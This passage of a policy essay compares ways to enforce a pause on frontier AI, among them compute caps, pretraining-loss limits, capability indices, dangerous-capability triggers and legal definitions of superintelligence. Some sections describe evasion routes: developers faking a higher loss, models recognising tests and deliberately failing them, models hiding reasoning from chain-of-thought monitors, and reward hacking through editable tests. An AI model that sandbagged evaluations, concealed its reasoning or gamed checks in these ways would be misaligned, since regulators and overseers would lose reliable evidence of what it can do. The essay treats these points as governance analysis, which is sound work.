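| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |

The answer depends heavily on r. MIRI uses an older estimate of threefold a year, which gives 4.2 years. Sixtyfold a year, the top of the range Barnett collected, would give about 13 months.

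MIRI's own margin is probably already gone. The team chose 10²⁴ FLOP with models and methods from around August 2025 in mind. In the 16 months since, methods would have improved about fourfold at the slower rate, or elevenfold at a rate of sixfold a year. A developer who stayed just under the limit today could therefore train the equivalent of a model that took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2025, which is more than the 3.3 × 10²⁴ that V3 took. The draft partly addresses this by warning that models trained at the limit might be much more capable by the time a treaty came into force.

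Governments could lower the limit to compensate, but not for long. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, they would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP within three years to keep that capability out of reach. That is below the level at which monitoring begins in MIRI's draft. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, could do that much computation in about ten days at DeepSeek's speed. The draft acknowledges that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

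Progress can also come in jumps. According to an estimate the MIRI team cites, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven on its own. That reduction equals roughly two years of ordinary progress. A steady trend would give governments some warning that a limit was failing, but a sudden improvement might not.

MIRI therefore combines its compute limit with restrictions on research into better algorithms. The list of approved techniques would help enforce these restrictions, because an inspector who found an unfamiliar method in a medium-sized run would have evidence of forbidden research. If the restrictions worked, the calculation above would be too pessimistic, but the compute limit would stay effective only as long as the research ban did.

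Another reason erosion might be slower at 10²⁴ FLOP than these figures suggest is that some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with mixture of experts, the design that lets V3 use only a fraction of its weights at a time. In his made-up example, it might save 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 75% at 10²⁵.

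If many improvements are like this, a rate measured on the largest models overstates what a developer could do under a low limit. Developers would also find it harder to discover such methods if they couldn't try them on large runs. But companies confined to small runs would put all their effort into methods that work there. Nobody has seen what a well-funded industry would achieve under those conditions, so it would be unwise to rely on the limit eroding more slowly.

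McCandlish expects capabilities to advance faster as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger. A government trying to lower its limit on a schedule would need to know how fast this was happening, and AI companies have the best evidence.

Anthropic gave METR unusually good access to study the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, and it would apply equally to a regulator that had to justify its numbers in public.

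### A first filter or a final decision

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities and risks, that developers can calculate it early, and that outsiders can check it. No other single measure available to regulators combines these advantages. Regulators can't test a model for dangerous abilities, for example, until the developer has built it.

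Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They want regulators to then use evaluations and risk assessments to decide what the developer has to do. They warn against deciding on compute alone because it is an imperfect proxy for risk. MIRI's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ goes well beyond this recommendation, although its middle band, where inspectors look at each run, is fairly close.

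Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab when she wrote *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), is more sceptical. She argues in the paper that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform larger, older ones, and researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. She concludes that the thresholds in force at the time were short-sighted and likely to fail, and proposes thresholds that move as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

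Later events have supported much of this. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a very large pretrained model that many people found disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A compute limit set between the two would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was apparently better at coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

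But the case for a compute limit is somewhat stronger than it looks. According to Transformer, developers moved away from ever-larger pretraining for two reasons that may be temporary. They had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, mostly after pretraining, and they were short of chips. By You's estimate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 and needed many of them to serve customers. With more chips, companies could use these methods on larger runs. A compute limit would still prevent that, even if it stopped few of the models companies were training in 2025.

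Hooker's moving thresholds would also suit supervision better than a moratorium. If a regulator wants to inspect the largest runs each year, it makes sense for the threshold to rise as runs grow. Under a moratorium, the limit would have to go down rather than up, because a rising limit would permit the growth it was supposed to stop.

Compute therefore works reasonably well for finding the training runs that need attention. A compute limit works as a ban only if it is low enough to allow for surprises, and a limit that low also catches many harmless projects. MIRI accepts this because it thinks setting the limit too high would be a much worse mistake. Someone who thinks superintelligence is distant, or fairly easy to control, would want a higher limit, and better measurement wouldn't settle that disagreement.

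### How much time a limit leaves

Even a government that knew exactly how much training compute was dangerous would be unwise to set the limit just below that amount, because it would have little time to react if somebody broke the rule. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran faced a similar problem. They designed the restrictions to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to notice a breach and respond.

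Some invented numbers illustrate the effect for AI. Suppose that models become dangerous at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that a company secretly continues training its best legal model on 1,000 hidden chips running at DeepSeek's speed. If the legal limit was 10²⁵ FLOP, the company needs another 10²⁵, which takes about 11 months. If the limit was 10²⁴, it needs another 1.9 × 10²⁵, which takes about 21 months. The higher limit therefore gives inspectors about ten months less to find the chips. The real difference would probably be larger, because the higher limit would also give the company a better legal model to speed up its research.

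A low limit helps much less against a government that breaks the rule openly. With 100,000 chips, the same two runs would take about three and six days. MIRI concedes that with so many chips in existence, there may be too little time to respond to such a breach. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but nobody could go on using AI at anything like today's scale. MIRI chose the more permissive version partly to preserve the use of existing models, even though it leaves less warning time.

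Existing models also reduce the benefit of a low limit. A violator could download a model that predates the rules and is stronger than those trained under them, then train it further. MIRI's cap on further training makes this illegal, but anyone willing to break the law could still get the weights. Governments could order companies to delete their strongest closed models. This would give violators a somewhat weaker starting point, but it would also take away systems that people had been told they could keep.

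### The protein model and the contract model

In case B, a laboratory trains a protein model with 100 billion weights on 1.7 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 2% over MIRI's limit, so the run is prohibited. If the laboratory left out 40 billion tokens, the run would fall just under 10²⁴ FLOP and could go ahead with the inspectors' approval. The two models would be almost identical, and neither could write a sentence or do AI research.

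A limit based on compute alone gives the wrong result here. MIRI's proposal would let the coalition authorise exceptions for medical technology and other activities it considers safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. The laboratory should get an exception, with supervision. Its training would then be legal because of the model's purpose, and the limit would only have brought the project to the coalition's attention.

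Supervision is still worthwhile, because a model that is useless for AI research could help someone design a pathogen. The revoked US order would have required the laboratory to report its run, which is ten times the order's threshold of 10²³ for biological models. The run is far below the general thresholds in the EU, California and New York.

The start-up in case C fine-tunes a downloadable model on 45 billion tokens of legal contracts. If the model has 37 billion active weights, that takes 9.99 × 10²¹ FLOP, just below the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval. With one billion more tokens, the start-up would have to submit all its code and data and wait for American and Chinese inspectors to approve the tool. Any numerical limit produces oddities like this near the threshold, but a quick approval procedure for familiar kinds of fine-tuning would make them tolerable.

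A start-up's small training run should be allowed, but the limit allows it only because of its size. A start-up that used an equally small run to train the same model to write AI research code wouldn't need permission either.

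## Setting a limit on measured capability

A limit on what models can do, rather than on the computing used to train them, could distinguish between those two start-ups. It would also remain effective for longer as methods improve, because a model that can run a research programme on its own is equally worrying whether it took 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

Nobody can test a model until it exists. By then the company has paid for it and wants to use it, and others may want to steal it. Testing unfinished versions gives some warning, but post-training can bring out abilities that nobody saw in the base model, as it did with DeepSeek's R1. Preventing a dangerous model, rather than deciding what to do with one that already exists, requires a measure that developers can track during training.

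### Pretraining loss

The leading candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has never seen. For each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tester notes the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. Suppose that for a passage of four tokens these probabilities are 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the average loss is

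(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) ÷ 4 ≈ 1.15.

A token predicted with certainty would add nothing to the total, while the 10% guess accounts for half of it. The same result can be written as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here, e to the power of 1.15 is about 3.2, so the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Researchers therefore also call the loss log-perplexity.

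Developers measure loss throughout pretraining and can forecast it fairly well from smaller runs, so a company would know when it was approaching a limit on loss and could stop in time. Better methods wouldn't weaken the limit, since a company that learned to reach the same loss with a sixth of the computing would still have to stop at that loss. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted in Mowshowitz's collection of reactions, prefers loss to compute for this reason, though he isn't sure that loss is the right measure for pacing.

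### OpenAI's proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on common limits based partly on loss. To start the process, he published OpenAI's own loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Companies usually keep such figures secret because competitors could use them to judge how good a company's pretraining is. OpenAI measured its loss on a private collection of its own code.

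| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Latest models | Below 0.8 | 45% or more | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki's argument is mainly that new abilities can appear unexpectedly. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved math problems for more than a year. When it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it started getting one groundbreaking result after another. Nobody had known in advance that this would happen at that loss. He thinks a similar burst of discoveries could come in pretraining research as early as 2027. A benchmark can test only for abilities that somebody has thought of, and models eventually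 master it, but he expects loss to remain informative.

He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it. One requirement would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they called perplexity the company's closest approximation to a model's IQ and wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people could still monitor the models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that they left open who would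 enforce the limits.

There may not be long to agree on the details. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for METR and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older rate.

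Pachocki concedes that it is hard to know where to set a limit. Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, so a loss of 0.70 doesn't indicate what the model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, said in a comment collected by Mowshowitz that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

The lowest possible loss is also unknown. It is above zero, because even a perfect model couldn't predict every token. Suppose it were 0.60 on OpenAI's test. A drop of 0.06 would then remove 15% of the avoidable loss if it started from 0.99, but 38% if it started from 0.76. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence near the minimum, so a regulator who lowered the limit in equal steps could allow more progress each time.

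He also acknowledges that figures from different companies aren't directly comparable, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. If one company's tokens average four bytes and another's average five, two equally good models would have losses of 0.8 and 1.0 on the same text, because the second has to predict more text with each token. Measuring loss per byte removes this difference, and both models score 0.29 bits per byte. According to Mowshowitz, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested using this measure. He also reported a loss of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 base model, which could be compared with OpenAI's figures because OpenAI had shared its test set and Microsoft uses the same tokens.

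Measuring every company's models on the same text is therefore possible if the companies cooperate. For now, as InfoCom notes, outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures. Pachocki also concedes a more serious problem, which is that loss doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining, including the training that turns a base model into a reasoning model.

### Why a loss limit can stop the weaker model

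Kaplan replied on December 4 in the article that also disclosed Anthropic's training compute. He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but argued that a limit on loss would miss much of the progress that matters. His main evidence is a comparison of loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of finished models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for four OpenAI models.

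| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89, OpenAI could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to train o1 and o3 to work through problems step by step. The same effect appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

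In a passage quoted in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A model with a very low loss is probably quite capable, but a model with a higher loss may be just as capable after enough further training. Governments enforcing a moratorium need an upper bound, so that they know the models they permit aren't too capable.

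His examples come from a period that suits his argument. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from something other than lower loss. But pretraining has improved rapidly since GPT-5.3. A limit of 0.80 at the start of 2026 would have stopped OpenAI from building the base model behind its mathematical results. Reinforcement learning on the older base models might have produced those results instead, but nobody has shown that it could have.

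Kaplan also worries that companies facing a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Reinforcement learning trains models in environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks. If an environment scores a program by running tests that the model can edit, training may reward the model for cheating. Anthropic uses thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

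Larger pretrained models may also behave better. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest of the four. This evidence is fairly weak because it covers only four models, all from one company, and Kaplan warns that models' growing awareness of tests makes the scores harder to interpret.

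Another argument for limiting pretraining is safety. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out where a monitor could read it. He also says that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when told to. Pachocki wants to prevent this loss of monitorability. Kaplan still thinks developers could catch specific misconduct, such as breaking out of a test environment, if they strengthened their monitoring models along with the models being monitored. That seems plausible for known kinds of misconduct, but Pachocki is mostly concerned about abilities that nobody has thought to look for.

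### How a company could fake a worse score

Companies usually want their models to score well, but under a capability limit they would want low scores, which are much easier to get. Kaplan thinks that small changes in training could raise a model's measured loss at almost no expense and without making the model less capable.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A company could build a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test text, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. A single Z would therefore make the model's average loss infinite, so the model would satisfy any limit.

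An auditor would notice that trick immediately, but others would be harder to judge. A company might change how it divides text into tokens, or train its model to predict several tokens at once or fill in gaps. Each of these changes can have a good technical reason, but each could also make the measured loss meaningless. The company might also leave data resembling the test out of the model's training. OpenAI's test set consists of its own code, so a model bad at code in that style would look weaker than it was.

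Larsen and his co-authors, who write for the AI Futures Project, would have auditors read the training code and data. The auditors might also train the model a little more to see whether hidden abilities came back quickly. This would probably catch the more obvious cheating. But the auditors would need access to an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a rule that looked like a single number would depend on their judgment.

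### Progress that builds up behind a limit

A limit on loss would stop companies from using better pretraining methods to build stronger models, but they could keep discovering such methods. The unused discoveries would create an overhang, which is progress that builds up under a restriction and can cause a jump in capability when the restriction ends or somebody breaks it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also raised this concern.

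Even a short delay creates a small overhang. Faisal reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November 2026. If methods improve sixfold a year, six weeks of research would give the same chips about 23% more effective compute by the time the run began. After an 18-month limit, they would have about 15 times their original effective compute. That assumes research continued at full speed, which might not happen if companies couldn't test their ideas on the largest models.

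OpenAI's loss curve may show an unplanned overhang. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied those improvements all at once, along with computing that had gone unused. OpenAI's president described the model code-named Spud, from around March, as two years of research coming together. gw offers this only as the explanation that alternatives must improve on, but it fits OpenAI's account, which attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and computing and only a little to automation.

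Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a perplexity limit, even a simple one that forbids models with lower perplexity for several months. They point out that nearly every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. Requiring companies to use more chips for customers leaves them with chips they can later move back to research, and delaying deployment leaves capable models ready to release. An overhang makes a limit harmful only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. If governments never lift the limit, or lift it gradually, the jump in capability may not happen.

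This is a good answer as long as somebody uses the time to improve safety and the limit doesn't end all at once. It works less well if a company can break the rule and catch up before others notice, or if a spy can steal the new methods and take them to a country without a limit. Larsen and his co-authors would therefore also restrict research into better pretraining methods. That would reduce the overhang but be much harder to enforce than a numerical limit.

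They don't think a perplexity limit could last on its own. They think it plausible that post-training could already turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build stronger systems despite the limit. They still see the proposal as a useful start because companies that had accepted one common standard could add to it. The danger is that everyone would treat the first standard as sufficient. They think the benefit of having a standard outweighs that danger, but only if a reasonable third party decides whether companies have complied. Pachocki's proposal doesn't say who that third party would be.

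### A single score from many tests

Kaplan would rather track several measures at once. Faisal lists a capability score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results for unreleased models. Kaplan also thinks these measures would fit with a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

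The ECI uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare people who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the group sets out the mathematics for a related index based on mathematics problems. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. If a is 3, the chances are 95% and 5%, so a correct answer to the harder question would be much better evidence of a stronger model.

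A program adjusts all these values together until the predicted results match the actual results as closely as possible. Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that not every model has to take every test. This helps because developers retire old tests as models master them. According to the companion page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them Anthropic's own. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with the public ones.

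This index would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, whereas a limit based on loss ranks them incorrectly. But the index is not precise enough for a legal limit. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a range of 151.54 to 158.38. If the legal limit were 155, nobody could say for certain whether Google had broken it. Anthropic's index was rising by about 15.5 points a year before its recent acceleration. If the public index rose at a similar rate, the range in Gemini 3 Pro's score would equal around five months of progress. A law could specify which end of the range counts, but using the top would stop some models that are below the limit, and using the bottom would allow some that are above it.

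The uncertainty tends to be worst for the strongest models, because few tests are hard enough for them. METR, for example, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of what the model couldn't do.

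The choice of tests also affects what a limit restricts. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures that depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, but not on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. A company could stay under a limit by neglecting the skills that count most toward the index while its model got better at something else, such as persuading people.

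Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. This is a serious problem for a speed limit that allows a set number of points a year, but it hardly affects a fixed cap, which only requires the measure to rank models correctly.

A limit on how fast capability may grow would also run into disputes about how fast it is growing now. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's own estimates of how much its progress had accelerated by the time of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year; if it began with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The estimate also depends on whether it includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI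 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's latest internal models raised the company's estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. A regulator who tested only released models would therefore notice the acceleration late.

The index is therefore better for deciding which models to examine than for deciding on its own which ones are legal. A law that did use the index would have to specify a single version, because adding tests can change the scores of models that have already passed.

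### Stopping when a model shows a dangerous ability

Governments could limit particular abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, rather than general capability. Many AI companies already have voluntary policies of this kind. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. To test for such an ability, they might ask novices to carry out a harmless version of a dangerous procedure, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how many in each group succeed.

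*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, would use such tests to trigger a pause. If a frontier model failed, its developer would stop training it and tell other developers, and they would all stop working on similar models. They would study the ability, add safeguards and resume only when the models met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could be voluntary, rest on a contract or a shared auditor, or be required by law. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities.

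A trigger like this interferes with development only when there is evidence of danger, which makes it attractive to people who think most new models are harmless. But Alaga and Schuett don't say how dangerous an ability must be to trigger a pause, and they call this one of the hardest parts of the scheme. They want a high threshold because a pause is very disruptive, but they also don't want to miss any dangerous model.

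Their pause would cover use as well as development. Developers would have to withhold the failed model and restrict access to similar ones already on the market, but the paper does not define "similar". The hospital in case A could lose its chatbot because a newer model from another company had failed a test. A moratorium meant to allow continued use would need to exempt existing models, or at least require separate evidence that they were dangerous before restricting them.

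The tests are also becoming less reliable, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it normally would, so a check for deception finds nothing. It could also deliberately fail at a dangerous task, so the test underestimates its abilities. Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of both tests and training as loss falls towards 0.70. Failing a safety test is still good evidence that a model is dangerous. But a regulator deciding whether development can resume has to rely on passes, which are becoming weaker evidence of safety.

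This problem probably affects loss less, because testers measure loss on ordinary text before reinforcement learning has taught the model to pursue goals, when it has less opportunity to respond strategically. For dangerous abilities, testers can train a copy of the model on a few examples of the task and see whether its performance jumps. This method makes it harder for the model to hide what it can do, but requires further training on dangerous tasks. If a moratorium banned such training for everyone, its own inspectors would have worse tests.

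### Old base models and small training runs

Under a loss limit, the company in case D could continue its reinforcement learning indefinitely, because regulators would measure the loss of the old base model, which is already fixed. If the company started from something like GPT-4, that loss would be about 0.91, far above the 0.70 or so that concerns Pachocki. OpenAI gained 22 AECI points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. A limit on the finished model's score could stop the company in case D, but only after it had trained the model or tested an intermediate version.

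The start-up in case C could easily meet either limit if its contract model stayed about as capable as the model it began with, but it might struggle to pay for the tests. A full set could easily cost more than the $16,000 training run. Exempting small runs from testing would also exempt the start-up that trains a model for AI research. A sensible compromise might be to test the original model thoroughly and give modified copies a few cheap tests of research and programming ability.

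Neither measure is useful in case B. The protein model doesn't predict English or computer code, and it can't take most of the tests behind the ECI. A capability limit would therefore not restrict it, which is the right result for a model that designs harmless proteins. Only a specific biological test would show whether it could also help design a pathogen.

The agents in cases E and F run on a model that is already on sale, so limits on new models wouldn't affect them until somebody used their work to train a successor. A government could make skill at AI research a trigger in its own right. But the model on sale might already be skilled enough to meet it, and the trigger would then also apply to the hospital's chatbot in case A if the chatbot ran on the same model.

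## Banning general or superintelligent systems and exempting narrow ones

A compute limit forbids the protein model in case B for being 2% too large, and a capability limit has almost nothing to measure in it. Legislators could avoid both problems by banning one kind of system by name and leaving other kinds alone. This would also be closer to what supporters of a moratorium want, since hardly any of them object to software that predicts protein shapes or steers cars. But inspectors would have to be able to recognise the banned kind, preferably before anyone builds it.

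### The Statement on Superintelligence

Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, this would last until scientists broadly agree that people can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". A separate introductory paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It also says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity.

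The Statement had 32,214 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Mowshowitz, who also signed, reads it as ruling out any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He added that the loudest critics didn't expect superintelligence within a few years, so if they were right, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in that time. Their forecast was easier to believe in 2025, before more than a thousand employees of AI companies warned that AI research may soon be automated.

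Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, complained that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He thought enforcement would need a global body with enormous power. He also couldn't see how existing research would continue if developers had to show that superintelligence was safe before anyone built it. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate.

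Tegmark's comparison is a good defence of signing the Statement, but it doesn't help much with drafting a law. Legislators eventually defined a child by age, which a factory inspector can check before the child starts work. Nobody can check whether an AI outperforms all humans at nearly everything until the AI exists, and by then the prohibition has failed.

The definition could also exempt a model that is far better than any human at hacking, persuasion and AI research but mediocre at enough other things. Lawyers could argue for years about what "significantly" and "essentially" mean. They could also argue about when the ban should end, because the Statement doesn't specify who decides whether scientists agree or which public has to approve.

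A court might start from a term's ordinary meaning rather than the experts' meaning. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms, notes that courts in many countries do this. It also warns that a term can stop matching the problem a law was meant to solve. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations a second, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade.

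MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that could destroy humanity, which is also hard to test for. The paper compares its ban with the international protocol on blinding laser weapons, which covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. An arms manufacturer knows whether it is designing such a laser, but an AI company could build a superintelligence without meaning to. The draft agreement therefore relies on limits on computing and research rather than on the definition.

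### What makes a model general

Generality is easier to recognise than superintelligence, because it shows up in weak models too. A narrow system may produce surprising results, but only within the tasks it was built for. A chess program can find a move that no grandmaster would have considered, but it won't develop the ability to write letters. The range of tasks a general model can do is hard to predict. OpenAI trained GPT-4 mainly to predict text, and it could do many things that nobody had specifically trained it for.

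The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different products. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act presume that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or forecasts the weather falls outside the definition even if its training used more computing than that.

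Checking whether a model can write is a crude test, but an inspector could do it in minutes and could predict the result from the training data. The protein model would clearly fall outside the definition.

The definition would need two changes before it could support a moratorium. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. That exception makes sense in a law about products, but a moratorium with the same exception would miss unreleased models like the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. The definition also covers nearly every chatbot of the past few years, including many that are harmless. A ban on all new general-purpose models would stop a university from training a small one for teaching, so the rule also needs a way to identify the dangerous ones.

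### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In 2025 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed considering an AI system's autonomy, generality and intelligence together. He uses these three words as an alternative meaning for AGI, which usually stands for artificial general intelligence. Autonomy is how far a system acts without people directing it, generality is how many kinds of task it can do, and intelligence is how well it does them. He thinks the most acute risks come from systems that are high in all three, a combination he said only humans had at the time.

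| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-playing program | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High, at driving |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| Simple personal assistant | High | High | Low |
| Expert system that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| Full AGI | High | High | High |

Aguirre would prohibit full AGI and superintelligence for now and allow other systems, taking more care with those that have two of the three properties. Much of the pressure on developers would come from liability. The developer of a system high in all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even without proof of carelessness, and its executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could reliably control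 it. Aguirre expects most companies to choose the safer designs.

Aguirre doesn't think liability is the right way to prevent large-scale risks to the public, so he would add licences and, as a backstop against superintelligence, two hard limits. The first would cap the total computing behind a model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit for training. The second would cap a system's running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do at full speed. The thousand agents in case E use about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a night, less than this cap would allow them in one second. Aguirre describes both numbers as adjustable starting points, but at that level the speed cap would not restrict automated research on the scale of case E.

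The three properties describe well what people fear. They are harder to use in a rule about building models, because a model's autonomy depends heavily on what happens after training, whereas its generality and intelligence come mostly from training. The hospital's chatbot in case A is general and capable but passive, since it only drafts letters. The agents in case E could run on the same weights. The two would get different results under Aguirre's test, which is sensible for a rule about use, but a regulator deciding whether a company may train the model needs a single answer for both uses. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a highly capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

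### Tools that become agents

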